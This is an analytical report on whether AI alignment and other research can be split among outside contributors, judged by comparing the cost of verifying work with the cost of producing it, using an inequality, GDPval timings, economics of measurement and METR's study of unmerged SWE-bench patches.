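# Verification Cost and Production Cost: A Test of Which Research Can Be Distributed

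## What the test says and where it comes from

The proposed test for whether a research project can be divided among many strangers is whether each piece of work takes much less effort to check than to produce. Applied to AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the test should help show which parts of the field could take in work from large numbers of outsiders and which parts would only overwhelm the people in charge with submissions.

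A programmer whom nobody on a software project has met might spend days writing a patch, a small change to the code. The project's automated tests run in minutes, and a patch that breaks something they cover will fail them. When volunteers mark craters in pictures of Mars, several of them mark the same picture without seeing each other's answers, and software compares the results, so no expert has to go over every picture again. When someone writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, the program rejects the proof if it has a gap. In all of these cases, the people receiving the work don't need to know who sent it, because they can rely on the check instead of trusting the sender.

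The following terms keep the same meaning throughout this report. A *contribution* is a piece of work that someone offers to a shared project, such as a patch, a label, a proof, a method, a finding or an argument. A *contributor* is the person or AI system that produces it. The *organisers* are the people who run the project and decide what to accept, and their time is the scarce resource. *Production cost* is the time and money it takes to make a contribution. *Verification cost* is the time and money it takes to decide, at a stated error rate, whether the contribution is good enough to accept.

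That last definition has to include the error rate, because otherwise any organiser could bring verification cost down to zero by accepting everything. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write software, builds the same condition into a ratio called the Verification Tax, which is the total cost of automated tests, human review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. Skipping tests or approving code without careful review can also lower the ratio, so the paper recommends reducing the cost of checking while holding reliability fixed. In these terms, work passes the test when the ratio is far below one. How far below depends partly on how many of the submissions are bad, and the full condition can be written as an inequality.

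It also matters who has to do the verifying. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that an author works out the structure of an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure. If a project has to convince five organisers separately, it needs five times the verification work.

### Correct, new, and worth having

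People can check whether a contribution is correct, whether it is new, or whether it matters. Ma calls these validity, novelty and significance. Checks that take little effort usually cover only validity. For example, passing tests are evidence that a patch works, but they don't show whether somebody else has already fixed the same fault or whether any user wanted the feature.

Recent examples come from a public database of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which marks the ones that are open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped move about 100 of the problems into the "solved" column within months, mostly by finding existing solutions that the database had missed. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao, who keeps a record of these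 AI results, cautions that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easier ones never had a serious attempt. A proof checker would therefore accept a correct proof of an Erdős problem whether it was a discovery, a rediscovery or an exercise.

A computer can't reliably tell whether a theorem is new just by checking that it is missing from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains that this test counts as new some trivial statements that an automated tool could prove unaided, as well as results that mathematicians have published in ordinary papers but never put into Lean. The paper proposes a system that judges novelty by a more elaborate procedure, so people are at least trying to make novelty easy to check.

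When a computer checks that a contribution is correct, it checks only that the contribution meets a *specification*, the statement of what the contribution must satisfy. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that acceptance by a proof checker does not establish that the formal statement faithfully captures the informal question. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a proof that Lean could check. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), mathematicians still could not settle four weeks later whether the formal version of one of the results meant what it was supposed to mean.

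Validity is often the hardest thing to check in an essay, though a machine can check it in a formal proof with almost no effort. Ma argues that a reviewer can often form a first impression of novelty and significance from an abstract, a figure and some knowledge of the field, but that checking validity means finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and judging whether the evidence supports the claims.

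Organisers can avoid some of this work by drawing up the list of tasks themselves, which largely settles novelty and importance before anyone starts. For example, nobody needs to ask whether a label on a given Mars picture is worth having, because the organisers chose the picture. They lose this advantage when contributors choose their own questions, as people who write research essays generally do.

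### Volunteers and the cost of integration

The ideas behind the test go back at least to 2001, when the law professor Yochai Benkler tried to explain in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm* how thousands of volunteers could build something as complicated as the Linux operating system without the usual direction from managers or prices. Economists writing about free software had mostly asked why anyone would work without owning the result. Benkler thought this question was nearly trivial once enough people could take part, because if 30,000 people share a job, each contributes so little that enjoyment or a bit of reputation is enough reward.

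In Benkler's account, three other things limit volunteer production. The work has to divide into pieces that people can do separately (modularity). The pieces have to be small enough to finish in a spare evening (granularity). And the cost of fitting them together into a finished product has to be bearable (the cost of integration). Quality control is part of integration, which Benkler wrote needs "some process for assuring the quality of individual contributions". He described managed review, as in Linux, where a hierarchy of developers decides what goes in; peer review, as at the news site Slashdot, where readers rated each other's comments; and averaging over repeated contributions, as in NASA's "clickworkers" project, the source of the Mars example above.

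Quality control matters more to Benkler's argument than its place on the list suggests. He thought the great advantage of volunteer production was that people choose their own tasks, since they know their talents and mood better than any manager could. But people also misjudge themselves, so a project that lets everyone choose needs a way to catch those who chose badly. He expected this to matter more for work that takes a rare skill, such as fixing a bug, than for work that nearly anyone can do, such as judging a comment.

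Benkler was fairly unworried about the effort integration would take. Software could automate some of it, and volunteers could do much of the rest. At Slashdot, for example, 90% of registered users could review the moderators. This reasoning works for rating comments and marking craters, but less obviously for academic science, which Benkler also counted as peer production, because reviewing a paper takes far longer than rating a comment and far fewer people can do it. The verification test takes the quality-control part of his third limit and compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, which gives a way to distinguish tasks like marking craters from tasks like writing papers.

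Business research reached a similar condition while studying contests in which a company posts a problem online and pays whoever sends the best solution. InnoCentive, a platform for such contests, had offered more than 2,000 of them to over 375,000 potential solvers by 2016. Afuah and Tucci (2012), in *Crowdsourcing As A Solution To Distant Search*, argued that whether a firm should do this depends on the problem, the knowledge it requires, the crowd, and the solutions the firm will have to evaluate. Schenk, Guittard and Pénin (2019), in *Open or proprietary?*, collect the conditions proposed in this literature, including that the problem splits into simple parts, that it is easy to specify, and that the solution is easy to evaluate. Ease of evaluation is only one of many conditions on their list. That may be about right for a firm choosing one winner, but a project that hopes to accept thousands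 of contributions has to evaluate thousands of times.

### The Polymath projects

Mathematicians ran into this cost directly in the Polymath Project. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, started it in January 2009 by proposing on his blog that a large group work on a research problem in the open, with anyone free to contribute. Hartnett (2026), in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, recounts that Tao joined at once and saw early on that good problems for the format would break into simpler sub-problems that people could work on in parallel, which is Benkler's modularity. Tao also saw that perhaps the biggest challenge would be moderating the contributions and checking that they were correct.

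The first project succeeded in its work on the Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns that must appear when one colours the cells of a grid. It took 27 mathematicians 37 days, according to Physics Today's review of Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. The group published under the name D.H.J. Polymath, and 15 more projects followed over the next decade. But the format never became the new way of doing mathematics that Tao had hoped for. Each additional participant made a mistake more likely, and Hartnett writes that the only protection was for a moderator to check all the work carefully by hand. The moderator's time therefore limited how many people could take part. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) had over twenty million statements to verify, and in *The Equational Theories Project* they give this limit as their reason for abandoning the Polymath model and having Lean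 do the checking.

This history is limited evidence, because it comes mainly from participants, especially Tao, and no one seems to have measured how many hours the moderators spent. Checking was also not the only obstacle. Blog comments are a poor medium for organising work, and Tao (2025), in slides for a talk, also blamed high barriers to entry for the rarity of large collaborations in mathematics. The model has not been abandoned, since Kalai (2026), in *Polymath News and AI*, announced plans for new projects that combine it with AI. Still, mathematicians nearly always agree in the end on whether a proof is right. If hand-checking held back an open project even in mathematics, it should be a bigger obstacle in fields without that agreement.

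In his book, Nielsen treats this agreement as a separate condition. He argues that online collaboration can scale up in disciplines with a "shared praxis", meaning roughly that members share methods and recognise a right answer when they see one. Without it, more verification may not help, because two careful checkers can do all the work and still disagree about whether to accept the result.

### Verifier's law

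A more recent claim sounds much like the test, and people could easily take one for the other. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He added a prediction: AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The background is reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system makes many attempts and a score on each attempt adjusts its later behaviour. Wei lists the properties that make a task suitable:

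- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- it is easy to rank solutions from worse to better.

Wei's examples range from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that are harder to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei also observes that preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases beforehand can often make checking easier. The same applies to shared projects, where organisers can spend a month on a test suite and then use it on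 every patch they receive.

As evidence, Wei cites AI benchmarks, most of which are easy to verify and have been solved by AI. He acknowledges that benchmarks that are hard to verify are less likely to become popular, which weakens this evidence. The word "proportional" is also imprecise, because nobody has a unit for verifiability. The direction of the claim is still plausible, and the ten machine-checked results of August 2026 are what one would expect if it were true.

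But Wei's law is about training, while the test is about dividing work. A patch that took two weeks to write and takes a maintainer an hour to review easily passes the test. An hour per attempt would be far too slow for a training run that depends on a great many attempts, which is why Wei asks for verification in seconds. Training also benefits from a ranking of solutions, whereas an organiser often needs to know only whether a solution is acceptable. Conversely, a task can have every property on Wei's list and still not be worth dividing. Many people can race to solve the same sudoku, but they gain little by each taking a few squares. Wei's law does not include a condition like Benkler's modularity because a single AI system can attempt the whole problem.

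Both claims apply when the contributors are AI systems. If Wei is right, the effort needed to produce work should fall soonest and most for work that is already easy to check.

### The kinds of alignment research

Alignment research is a mixture of quite different activities, and there is no reason to expect one verdict for all of them. The contributions that a shared project might receive fall roughly into these kinds:

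- Evaluation software: code that measures how AI systems behave, for instance whether a model will deceive its user to finish a task.
- Labelled data: judgements on single items, such as whether a given answer is harmful.
- Formal results: theorems about learning systems or agents, with their proofs.
- Training methods and attacks: new ways to make a model behave safely, and new ways to make an apparently safe model misbehave.
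- Experimental findings: claims about what existing AI systems do, or about what happens inside them.
- Conceptual work: arguments on questions that neither experiment nor proof settles yet, such as what it would take to keep control of a system more capable than the people overseeing it.

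## When distributing work saves the organiser time

Whether organisers save time by opening any of these kinds of research to strangers depends on more than the ratio of verification cost to production cost. They have to check bad submissions as well as good ones, repair the damage from the bad ones they sometimes accept, and fit whatever they accept into the rest of the project. Distributing the work saves them time if, with all this included, getting one good contribution from strangers takes fewer organiser hours than producing the same thing themselves.

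### Building the inequality

Suppose the organisers of a library of evaluation software want 200 small additions, each of which would take one of them 8 hours to write. The time an organiser needs to do one piece alone is c_o, so here c_o = 8 hours. They are considering asking the public to write the additions instead.

Automated tests would do most of the checking, but an organiser would still spend c_v = 0.1 hours, or six minutes, on each submission. Suppose that only one submission in five is good, meaning that the organisers would want to keep it. (A correct patch for a fault that somebody else has already fixed counts as bad.) The share of good submissions, p, is then 0.2, and the organisers have to check five submissions on average to find a good one. Checking therefore takes c_v/p, or half an hour, per good addition.

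Organisers can reject good submissions and accept bad ones. Let s be the chance that they accept a good submission. The checking time per good contribution accepted then becomes c_v/(p·s), so if s is 0.5, they have to check twice as many submissions to get the same amount of good work. Let f be the chance that they accept a bad submission, which is a *false acceptance*, and let L be the hours of organiser time lost as a result. Organisers check an average of 1/(p·s) submissions for each good one they accept. A share 1 − p of those are bad, and organisers accept a fraction f of the bad ones, so the expected loss per good contribution accepted is (1 − p)·f·L/(p·s).

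Let h be Benkler's cost of integration, without the quality control that the other terms already cover. Finally, somebody has to write the automated tests in the first place. That takes S hours, which the organisers spend once and can spread over N, the number of good contributions they accept. Distributing the work saves them time if

S/N + [c_v + (1 − p)·f·L] / (p·s) + h < c_o

In the software example, let S = 40, N = 200 and h = 0.5, and assume for now that the check never errs, so that s = 1 and f = 0. The left side is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 hours, against 8 hours for doing the work alone. The organisers spend 240 hours on all 200 additions instead of 1,600. They would save time as long as more than about one submission in 73 was good. But if they wanted only five additions, the test suite alone would take 8 hours per addition, and it would be faster to write the additions themselves.

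Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the organisers want essays on an open conceptual question. Each would take them 80 hours to write, and judging a submission takes 6 hours of careful reading. There is no test suite to build, so S = 0, and h is again 0.5. If the organisers judge perfectly and one essay in twenty is good, each good essay takes them 120.5 hours, far more than the 80 they would need to write it themselves. If one in ten is good, the time falls to 60.5 hours and the call for essays saves time. But perfect judgement is a strong assumption for this kind of work. Suppose one in ten is still good, but the organisers accept one in twenty of the bad essays, and each mistake wastes 100 hours because colleagues build on the argument before anyone notices the flaw. The time per good essay rises to 105.5 hours, and the call no longer saves time.

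| Invented case | c_v | p | f | L | Hours per good contribution | Hours to do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | – | 1.2 | 8 |
| Essays | 6 | 0.05 | 0 | – | 120.5 | 80 |
| Essays, more of them good | 6 | 0.1 | 0 | – | 60.5 | 80 |
| Essays, with false acceptances | 6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 105.5 | 80 |
| Software, with false acceptances | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 100 | 21.2 | 8 |

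The last row applies the same error rate and the same loss to the software. Checking still takes six minutes, but the project now loses time on every addition. A 100-hour loss is large for a small patch, though a security hole could easily cause one. Distributing work that is very quick to check can therefore still lose the project time, if the check misses a few mistakes that take many hours to put right.

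The organisers might not notice this, because they see their acceptance rate but not p. In the fourth row, they would accept 14.5% of the essays, and nearly a third of those would be bad.

### What the plain ratio leaves out

If we ignore errors and the smaller terms, the inequality reduces to c_v/p < c_o, or c_v/c_o < p. The ratio of checking time to working time must therefore be lower than the share of submissions that are good. In the essay example, checking takes 6 hours and writing takes 80, a ratio of 0.075, so the call for essays fails when one submission in twenty (0.05) is good. The limit on checking time is half the working time when half the submissions are good, and a hundredth of it when one in a hundred is good.

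The production cost in this comparison is the organiser's. The inequality leaves out the time contributors spend, since an essay takes 6 hours to judge whether its author spent a year on it or ten minutes. A project can therefore pass the test while wasting a great deal of other people's time. If one essay in ten is good and each takes its author 80 hours, contributors spend 720 hours on rejected essays for every essay the organiser keeps.

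The contributor's effort matters indirectly, because people who have to work for weeks on a submission will mostly not bother unless they think it has a chance. This raises p and reduces the number of submissions. The filter weakens when AI can write a plausible submission in minutes.

By the same inequality, cutting verification cost can increase the total cost if the error rate rises. Suppose that the essay organisers in the fourth row skim each essay for one hour, and that f rises from 0.05 to 0.3 as a result. Reading time per good essay falls from 60 hours to 10, but the expected loss from false acceptances rises from 45 hours to 270, and the total rises from 105.5 to 280.5. Anyone who recorded only the reading time would think the project had become six times more efficient. The same standard has to apply to c_o, because organisers also make mistakes in their own work and would normally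 spend some time looking for them.

L is probably the hardest term to estimate. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, contrast a buggy software prototype, which wastes an afternoon, with a flawed research claim, which can mislead a whole field. The second kind of loss is hard to measure in hours. In alignment research, an organiser might accept a flawed argument that an AI training method is safe, which could harm people outside the project.

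Even when a project passes the test, the hours available for checking limit how much it can accept. Suppose the organisers have 1,000 hours a year. In the error-free software example, they could write 125 additions alone or accept 960 from strangers. In the error-free essay example with p = 0.1, they could write 12 essays alone or accept 16 after reading about 165. The essay project passes the test, but its organisers gain only four essays from a year of reading. More contributors would not increase that gain unless they raised p.

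The right side of the inequality assumes that the organisers could do the piece themselves, but organisers often ask strangers because they can't. *Crowdsourcing As A Solution To Distant Search* describes this as turning distant search into local search. A firm would have to look far beyond what it knows to find the answer, whereas somebody in the crowd may already be close to it. In that case c_o is enormous or has no meaning, and nearly any call for contributions would pass the test. But organisers shouldn't spend 500 hours getting something that is worth only 50 to them. It then makes more sense to replace c_o with the number of hours they would be willing to give up for the contribution, though for conceptual research they may have little idea what that number is.

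### Measured times from GDPval

These examples show how the verdict can change, but not what it is for real work. In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured several of the terms for a related case, in which the contributor is an AI model and the organiser is a professional who could do the job unaided. They collected tasks from 44 occupations, each modelled on something an experienced professional had produced at work. For a subset of 220 tasks, the professionals reported that the job took 404 minutes on average. Monitoring software recorded that an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's attempt. Verification therefore took about 27% as long as production.

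The paper then calculates the expected time for the job if the professional asks a model for an attempt, reviews it, and repeats this until an attempt is good enough. Let M be the time the model takes per attempt, R the time each review takes, and w the model's win rate, which is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to the human professional's. The expected time is (M + R)/w, which has the same form as c_v/p, with w in place of p.

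| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without review | Speed gain with one try | Speed gain with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

GPT-4o produced its work 327 times faster than the professionals did, but the work was so rarely good enough that reviewing attempts until one succeeded would take more than twice as long as doing the job by hand. GPT-5 was much slower than GPT-4o but still saved time. The break-even point is about where the simple form of the test puts it. When review takes 27% of production time, a model has to succeed a little over 27% of the time to save any, and o4-mini, at 29.1%, saved only a little time.

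In the one-try column, the professional reviews a single attempt and does the job by hand if it fails. If the job takes time H by hand, the expected total is M + R + (1 − w)·H. This is less than H exactly when M + R is less than w·H, which is also the condition for repeated tries to save time. The number of tries therefore affects how much time the professional can lose, but not whether using the model saves time. One try with GPT-4o adds about 15% to the time the job takes, while repeated tries add about 118%.

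That suggests a cautious way to run an open project: check a small batch of submissions, estimate p, and stop if it is too low. This works best where checking is quick. Twenty patches from the invented software project take two hours to check. Twenty essays take 120 hours, and if one in twenty is good on average, there is a 36% chance that the batch contains no good essays. The error-free essay project breaks even when about 7.5% of essays are good, so the organisers would need to distinguish a rate of one good essay in twenty from a rate of two in twenty, which they can't do reliably with a batch of twenty.

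GDPval's calculation underestimates the models in some respects. It counts a tie with the human professional as a failure. It also assumes that later attempts are no better than the first, although, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, a professional would correct the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. In another respect it overestimates them, because it assumes that the review is infallible (s = 1 and f = 0). Human experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement must be about taste, but some is very likely error.

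The paper also says that it leaves out L, the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to the human version, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". GPT-5's advantage with repeated tries is roughly 113 minutes per task. If reviewers let through one failed attempt in twenty, that advantage would disappear once the average mistake cost more than about 24 hours. A wrong diagnosis could cost that much, though a badly formatted slide deck wouldn't.

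Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 70.9% for that model, this time counting ties as well as wins. If a tie is good enough and review still takes 109 minutes, a professional would spend about 154 minutes reviewing for each usable piece of work, compared with 404 minutes to produce it. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks newer models on these tasks, but its Elo scores only rate models relative to one another, so they can't be used as w.

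Review time limits how much time a model can save, however good it gets. A model that won every time and answered instantly would make the professional 3.7 times faster, because 404 minutes of work would become 109 minutes of review. Going beyond that requires reviewing faster or trusting the model enough to skip some of the review. GDPval's automated grader is an attempt to make review faster. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, not far below their agreement with one another, but the paper still recommends human experts for grading.

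These tasks are also favourable for the test, because each came with a precise request and the necessary files. Research seldom starts that way. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to less than half their length, partly because it struggled to work out what the task required.

### The economics of measurement

Economists had found the c_v/p term long before anyone applied it to AI. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, considers someone buying oranges for their juice. The skin hides the pulp, so the buyer has to pick up each orange and guess. A buyer who wants only oranges from the top quarter will inspect four, on average, for each one bought, so the real price of an orange is the label price plus the cost of four inspections. That inspection cost is c_v/p with p = 0.25.

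Barzel mainly asked who should do the inspecting. If the seller sorts the oranges, each orange is inspected once. If the buyers sort them, several people may inspect the same orange. When inspection takes both sides the same effort, less effort is therefore spent in total if the seller does it, and Barzel argues that competition will force sellers to. An open project can get some of this benefit by publishing its tests, so that contributors can run them at home and not send in patches that fail. That raises p without taking up the organisers' time. But volunteers have less reason to check their work than sellers do, because a volunteer who sends in an untested patch loses very little, whereas a seller of badly sorted oranges loses customers.

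Relying on the other party's inspection also requires a reason to trust it. Barzel suggests that brand names and warranties provide this reason in markets, because a seller who supplies a bad item loses reputation or has to give a refund. Somebody who contributes once under an unfamiliar name has no reputation to lose, but the idea behind a warranty is easier to apply. A buyer can often find defects easily by using the product, and a software project can likewise accept a patch, watch what happens, and remove it if it causes trouble, which keeps L small. Removal helps much less with an argument that other researchers have already built on.

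Barzel also gives a reason f might not stay fixed. A buyer who wants strong rope will test a short piece at the end, so the rope maker may strengthen only the end. Similarly, contributors who know what the organisers check can improve that and neglect the rest. The chance that a bad submission gets through may then be much higher than it was when the organisers tested their check on honest work.

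Barzel's account is in one respect more favourable to open calls than the inequality. Inspecting a terrible orange takes no longer than inspecting a mediocre one, but finding an exceptionally good one brings an extra gain, so buyers benefit from variety. The inequality, by contrast, treats all good contributions as equally valuable. If one essay in a thousand would change how a whole field thinks, finding it could be worth reading the other 999. But this argument holds only if readers recognise the essay, and exceptional conceptual work may be what they are most likely to misjudge.

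Barzel's answer for work that fails the test is to bring it inside the firm. Separate firms will trade with each other at the points where output is easy to measure. In Birmingham in the 1860s, for example, several major industries consisted of many one-man firms. A single firm will carry out the steps between those points, paying its employees for their time and effort, which are easier to measure than their output. Barzel was building partly on the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, who argued in 1972 that when a team makes something, it is hard to tell from the result what each member contributed. In a passage that Barzel quotes, they imagine wheat whose quality varies in subtle ways with how the farmer grew it. A buyer may then do better to take over the farm and supervise the growing than to try to judge the grain.

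Barzel supports this theory only with casual observations and says the paper contains no serious tests. The theory also assumes that a supervisor who can't judge the product can at least judge the work that goes into it. That is plausible for wheat, but less so for research, where somebody can read all the right papers and work long hours without having a useful idea.

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes two ways an organisation can control work, by measuring output or by watching behaviour. A tin-can factory can watch behaviour, since anyone who follows the right steps will make a proper can. A fashion boutique can't write down what makes a good buyer, but it can measure sales. A corporate research laboratory can do neither, because no set of rules leads reliably to discoveries, and the value of a discovery may take ten,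 twenty or even fifty years to become clear.

Ouchi thinks laboratories therefore control people mainly by choosing them carefully. They recruit a few researchers whose long training has given them the right values as well as the right skills, and they maintain those values through rituals such as seminars, society meetings and journal articles. Ouchi calls this a "clan", as opposed to a market, which works through prices, or a bureaucracy, which works through rules and supervision.

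Ouchi's main evidence that markets need less administration is a company in which 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouses that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400 people. The comparison is loose, because warehouse workers have to move boxes however easily their performance can be measured, and because managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing department than of the warehouses. The laboratory is an illustration rather than a case Ouchi studied, but it recognisably describes how research groups hire.

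The inequality also suggests why careful hiring might work where an open call does not. Suppose, in another invented example, that the essay organisers spend 40 hours choosing a researcher, who then writes ten essays, of which five are good. For each good essay, choosing the researcher takes 8 hours, reading takes 12 and integration takes half an hour. The total is 20.5 hours, against the 80 it would take the organisers to write one. They also have to pay a salary, which the inequality leaves out because it covers only their time. The essays are still as hard to judge. The saving comes from assuming that p rises to 0.5, so it depends on whether the organisers can recognise a good researcher more reliably than they can recognise a good essay.

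Members of a clan, Ouchi's term for a group held together by shared values, may be able to judge one another's work because they can watch the same person over several years. Barzel (2005), in *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs*, notes that buyers in long-term relationships can rely on subjective measurement, whereas a contractual guarantee needs objective measurements that an outsider can verify. A project that accepts work from strangers is closer to the contractual case. A clan is also hard to enlarge, because an open call would bring in high turnover and people of very different backgrounds, and Ouchi thinks clans cope badly with both.

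## Code checked by tests

A project that accepts work from strangers needs an objective way to measure it. Software tests come close, because two people who run the same tests on the same patch should get the same result.

A patch usually starts with an issue, a public note describing a fault or a missing feature. A contributor writes code to address the issue and submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the code into the project. A server runs the tests automatically. If they pass, a maintainer (the usual name for an organiser of an open-source project) reads the code, often asks for changes, and eventually merges or rejects it. Writing the code takes the contributor's time, and running the tests takes only machine time. Describing the issue and reviewing the code take human time, usually the organisers'. So does maintaining the code after it is merged, because the contributor may never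 come back.

The tests have to show that a patch fixes the issue and breaks nothing else. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects, uses separate tests for each purpose. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark runs both kinds on every patch an AI model writes. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code, so a patch that passes them has probably fixed the issue. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass on the old code, so a patch that fails one has broken something.

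Pass-to-pass tests reduce the work of checking each patch as patches accumulate. People wrote them for earlier work, and running them on each later patch takes little machine time. In the invented software example, the 40 hours spent on the test suite would come to 72 seconds per patch if the project accepted 2,000 patches instead of 200. New behaviour needs new tests, but the contributor can write those. The suite also needs some upkeep. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI agents working on a library of AI evaluations, includes routines for repairing failing tests and for marking tests that take more than ten seconds.

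The work of reviewing each patch doesn't shrink in this way, because somebody has to read the 2,000th patch as well as the first. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in hardware and software design, gives an idea of how long that takes. The researchers had agents fix bugs in CIRCT, an open-source toolkit for designing chips. A graduate student who was new to the code then spent about an hour per issue reviewing the fixes, and ten more minutes preparing each pull request. The team did this before submitting anything, so that the maintainers would not have to sort good AI-written patches from bad ones. Barzel recommended the same arrangement for oranges, with the seller doing the sorting. The maintainers still reviewed what they received, though a maintainer who knew the code would presumably have needed less than an hour per issue.

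### What tests leave out

One task in a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human developer's version came with 26 test cases, which covered empty text, positions counted from the end, Hindi and Chinese characters, and emoji with different skin tones. A patch that passes all 26 very probably cuts text correctly, but it could still lack documentation, repeat code already in the library, or be so convoluted that nobody wants to change it later.

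A program can easily check formatting, but design is harder to check automatically. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* tells contributors to use the framework's existing components wherever possible, to write comments that explain why the code does something, and to let a program crash instead of hiding an error. Code can violate all of this advice and still pass every test. The organisers lose hours to it months later, when they try to change the code, so that time belongs in L, the inequality's term for hours lost to a false acceptance.

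Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request are sometimes too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change rather than every possible solution. For example, if a test checks for the exact wording of an error message, a correct patch that words the message differently will fail. This lowers s, the chance that a good submission passes.

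### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

METR has tried twice to measure how much the tests miss. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, without showing it the tests. The model's patches passed all the tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

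Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work properly. METR estimated that repairing a test-passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, while the projects' own developers had averaged 78 minutes to resolve the issues from scratch. If the server rejects failing patches without taking the maintainer's time, using the others saves time as long as each takes less than about 52 minutes to review. So these patches may well have been worth having, although none was finished. But this rests on four patches, and the people who estimated the repair times did not maintain the projects.

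METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used real maintainers and a much larger sample. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. To see how consistent maintainers' decisions are, METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. It did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

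The maintainers accepted 68% of these human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were as acceptable as the human ones would score 100%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

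Some of the rejected patches were just badly written, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The difference matters for L, because clumsy code might later waste an hour of somebody's time, while a patch that breaks something else could take days to track down. Test scores can also mislead organisers about progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to having only quality problems. Organisers who looked only at test results would have seen a substantial improvement, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more patches.

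If a patch that the project once merged counts as good, the 68% figure means that s was only about 0.68 for expert reviewers of ordinary code. That probably makes the reviewers look worse than they are, because they were working on old versions of the code without the usual automatic checks. They also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. In normal work they would have asked for a small change and then accepted the patch.

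METR does not conclude that AI models can't write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, without the feedback human developers normally get, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. Better models should raise p, the share of submissions that are good. But they don't make the tests better at distinguishing a well-designed patch from a clumsy one, so a project still needs a reviewer or a good reason to trust the contributor. METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took (c_v) and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves (c_o), but the published results don't include these times.

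### Safety evaluations that run and safety evaluations that measure something

Inspect Evals shows how this works for alignment software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, started this open library of evaluations in 2024 with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. At launch, the UK institute wrote that organisations had been building the same evaluations separately, and it invited outsiders to contribute to a common collection.

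*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how contributions to the repository were checked. For the first two years, a typical contribution was a new implementation of a published evaluation. A server ran the tests. The contributor also ran well-known AI models on the evaluation, and their scores had to come within 5% of the published ones. Because running a whole evaluation can be expensive, contributors often used a random sample costing at most $100, or 10–20% of the data, which could miss rare faults.

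Scores often failed to match because the original paper had left out a setting, and a person still had to find out which one. Reviewers also read records of the runs to check that models failed because the tasks were hard, not because a tool was broken. But a published score works much like an answer key, so it is usually clear when the checking is finished.

A newcomer can do this kind of job. *Fit testing AI benchmarking* is a former iOS engineer's account of getting a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty accepted within three weeks. The work felt familiar because, like the engineer's old job, it meant writing to a specification and making sure the tests covered the code. It did not require deciding whether the benchmark's questions measure moral reasoning.

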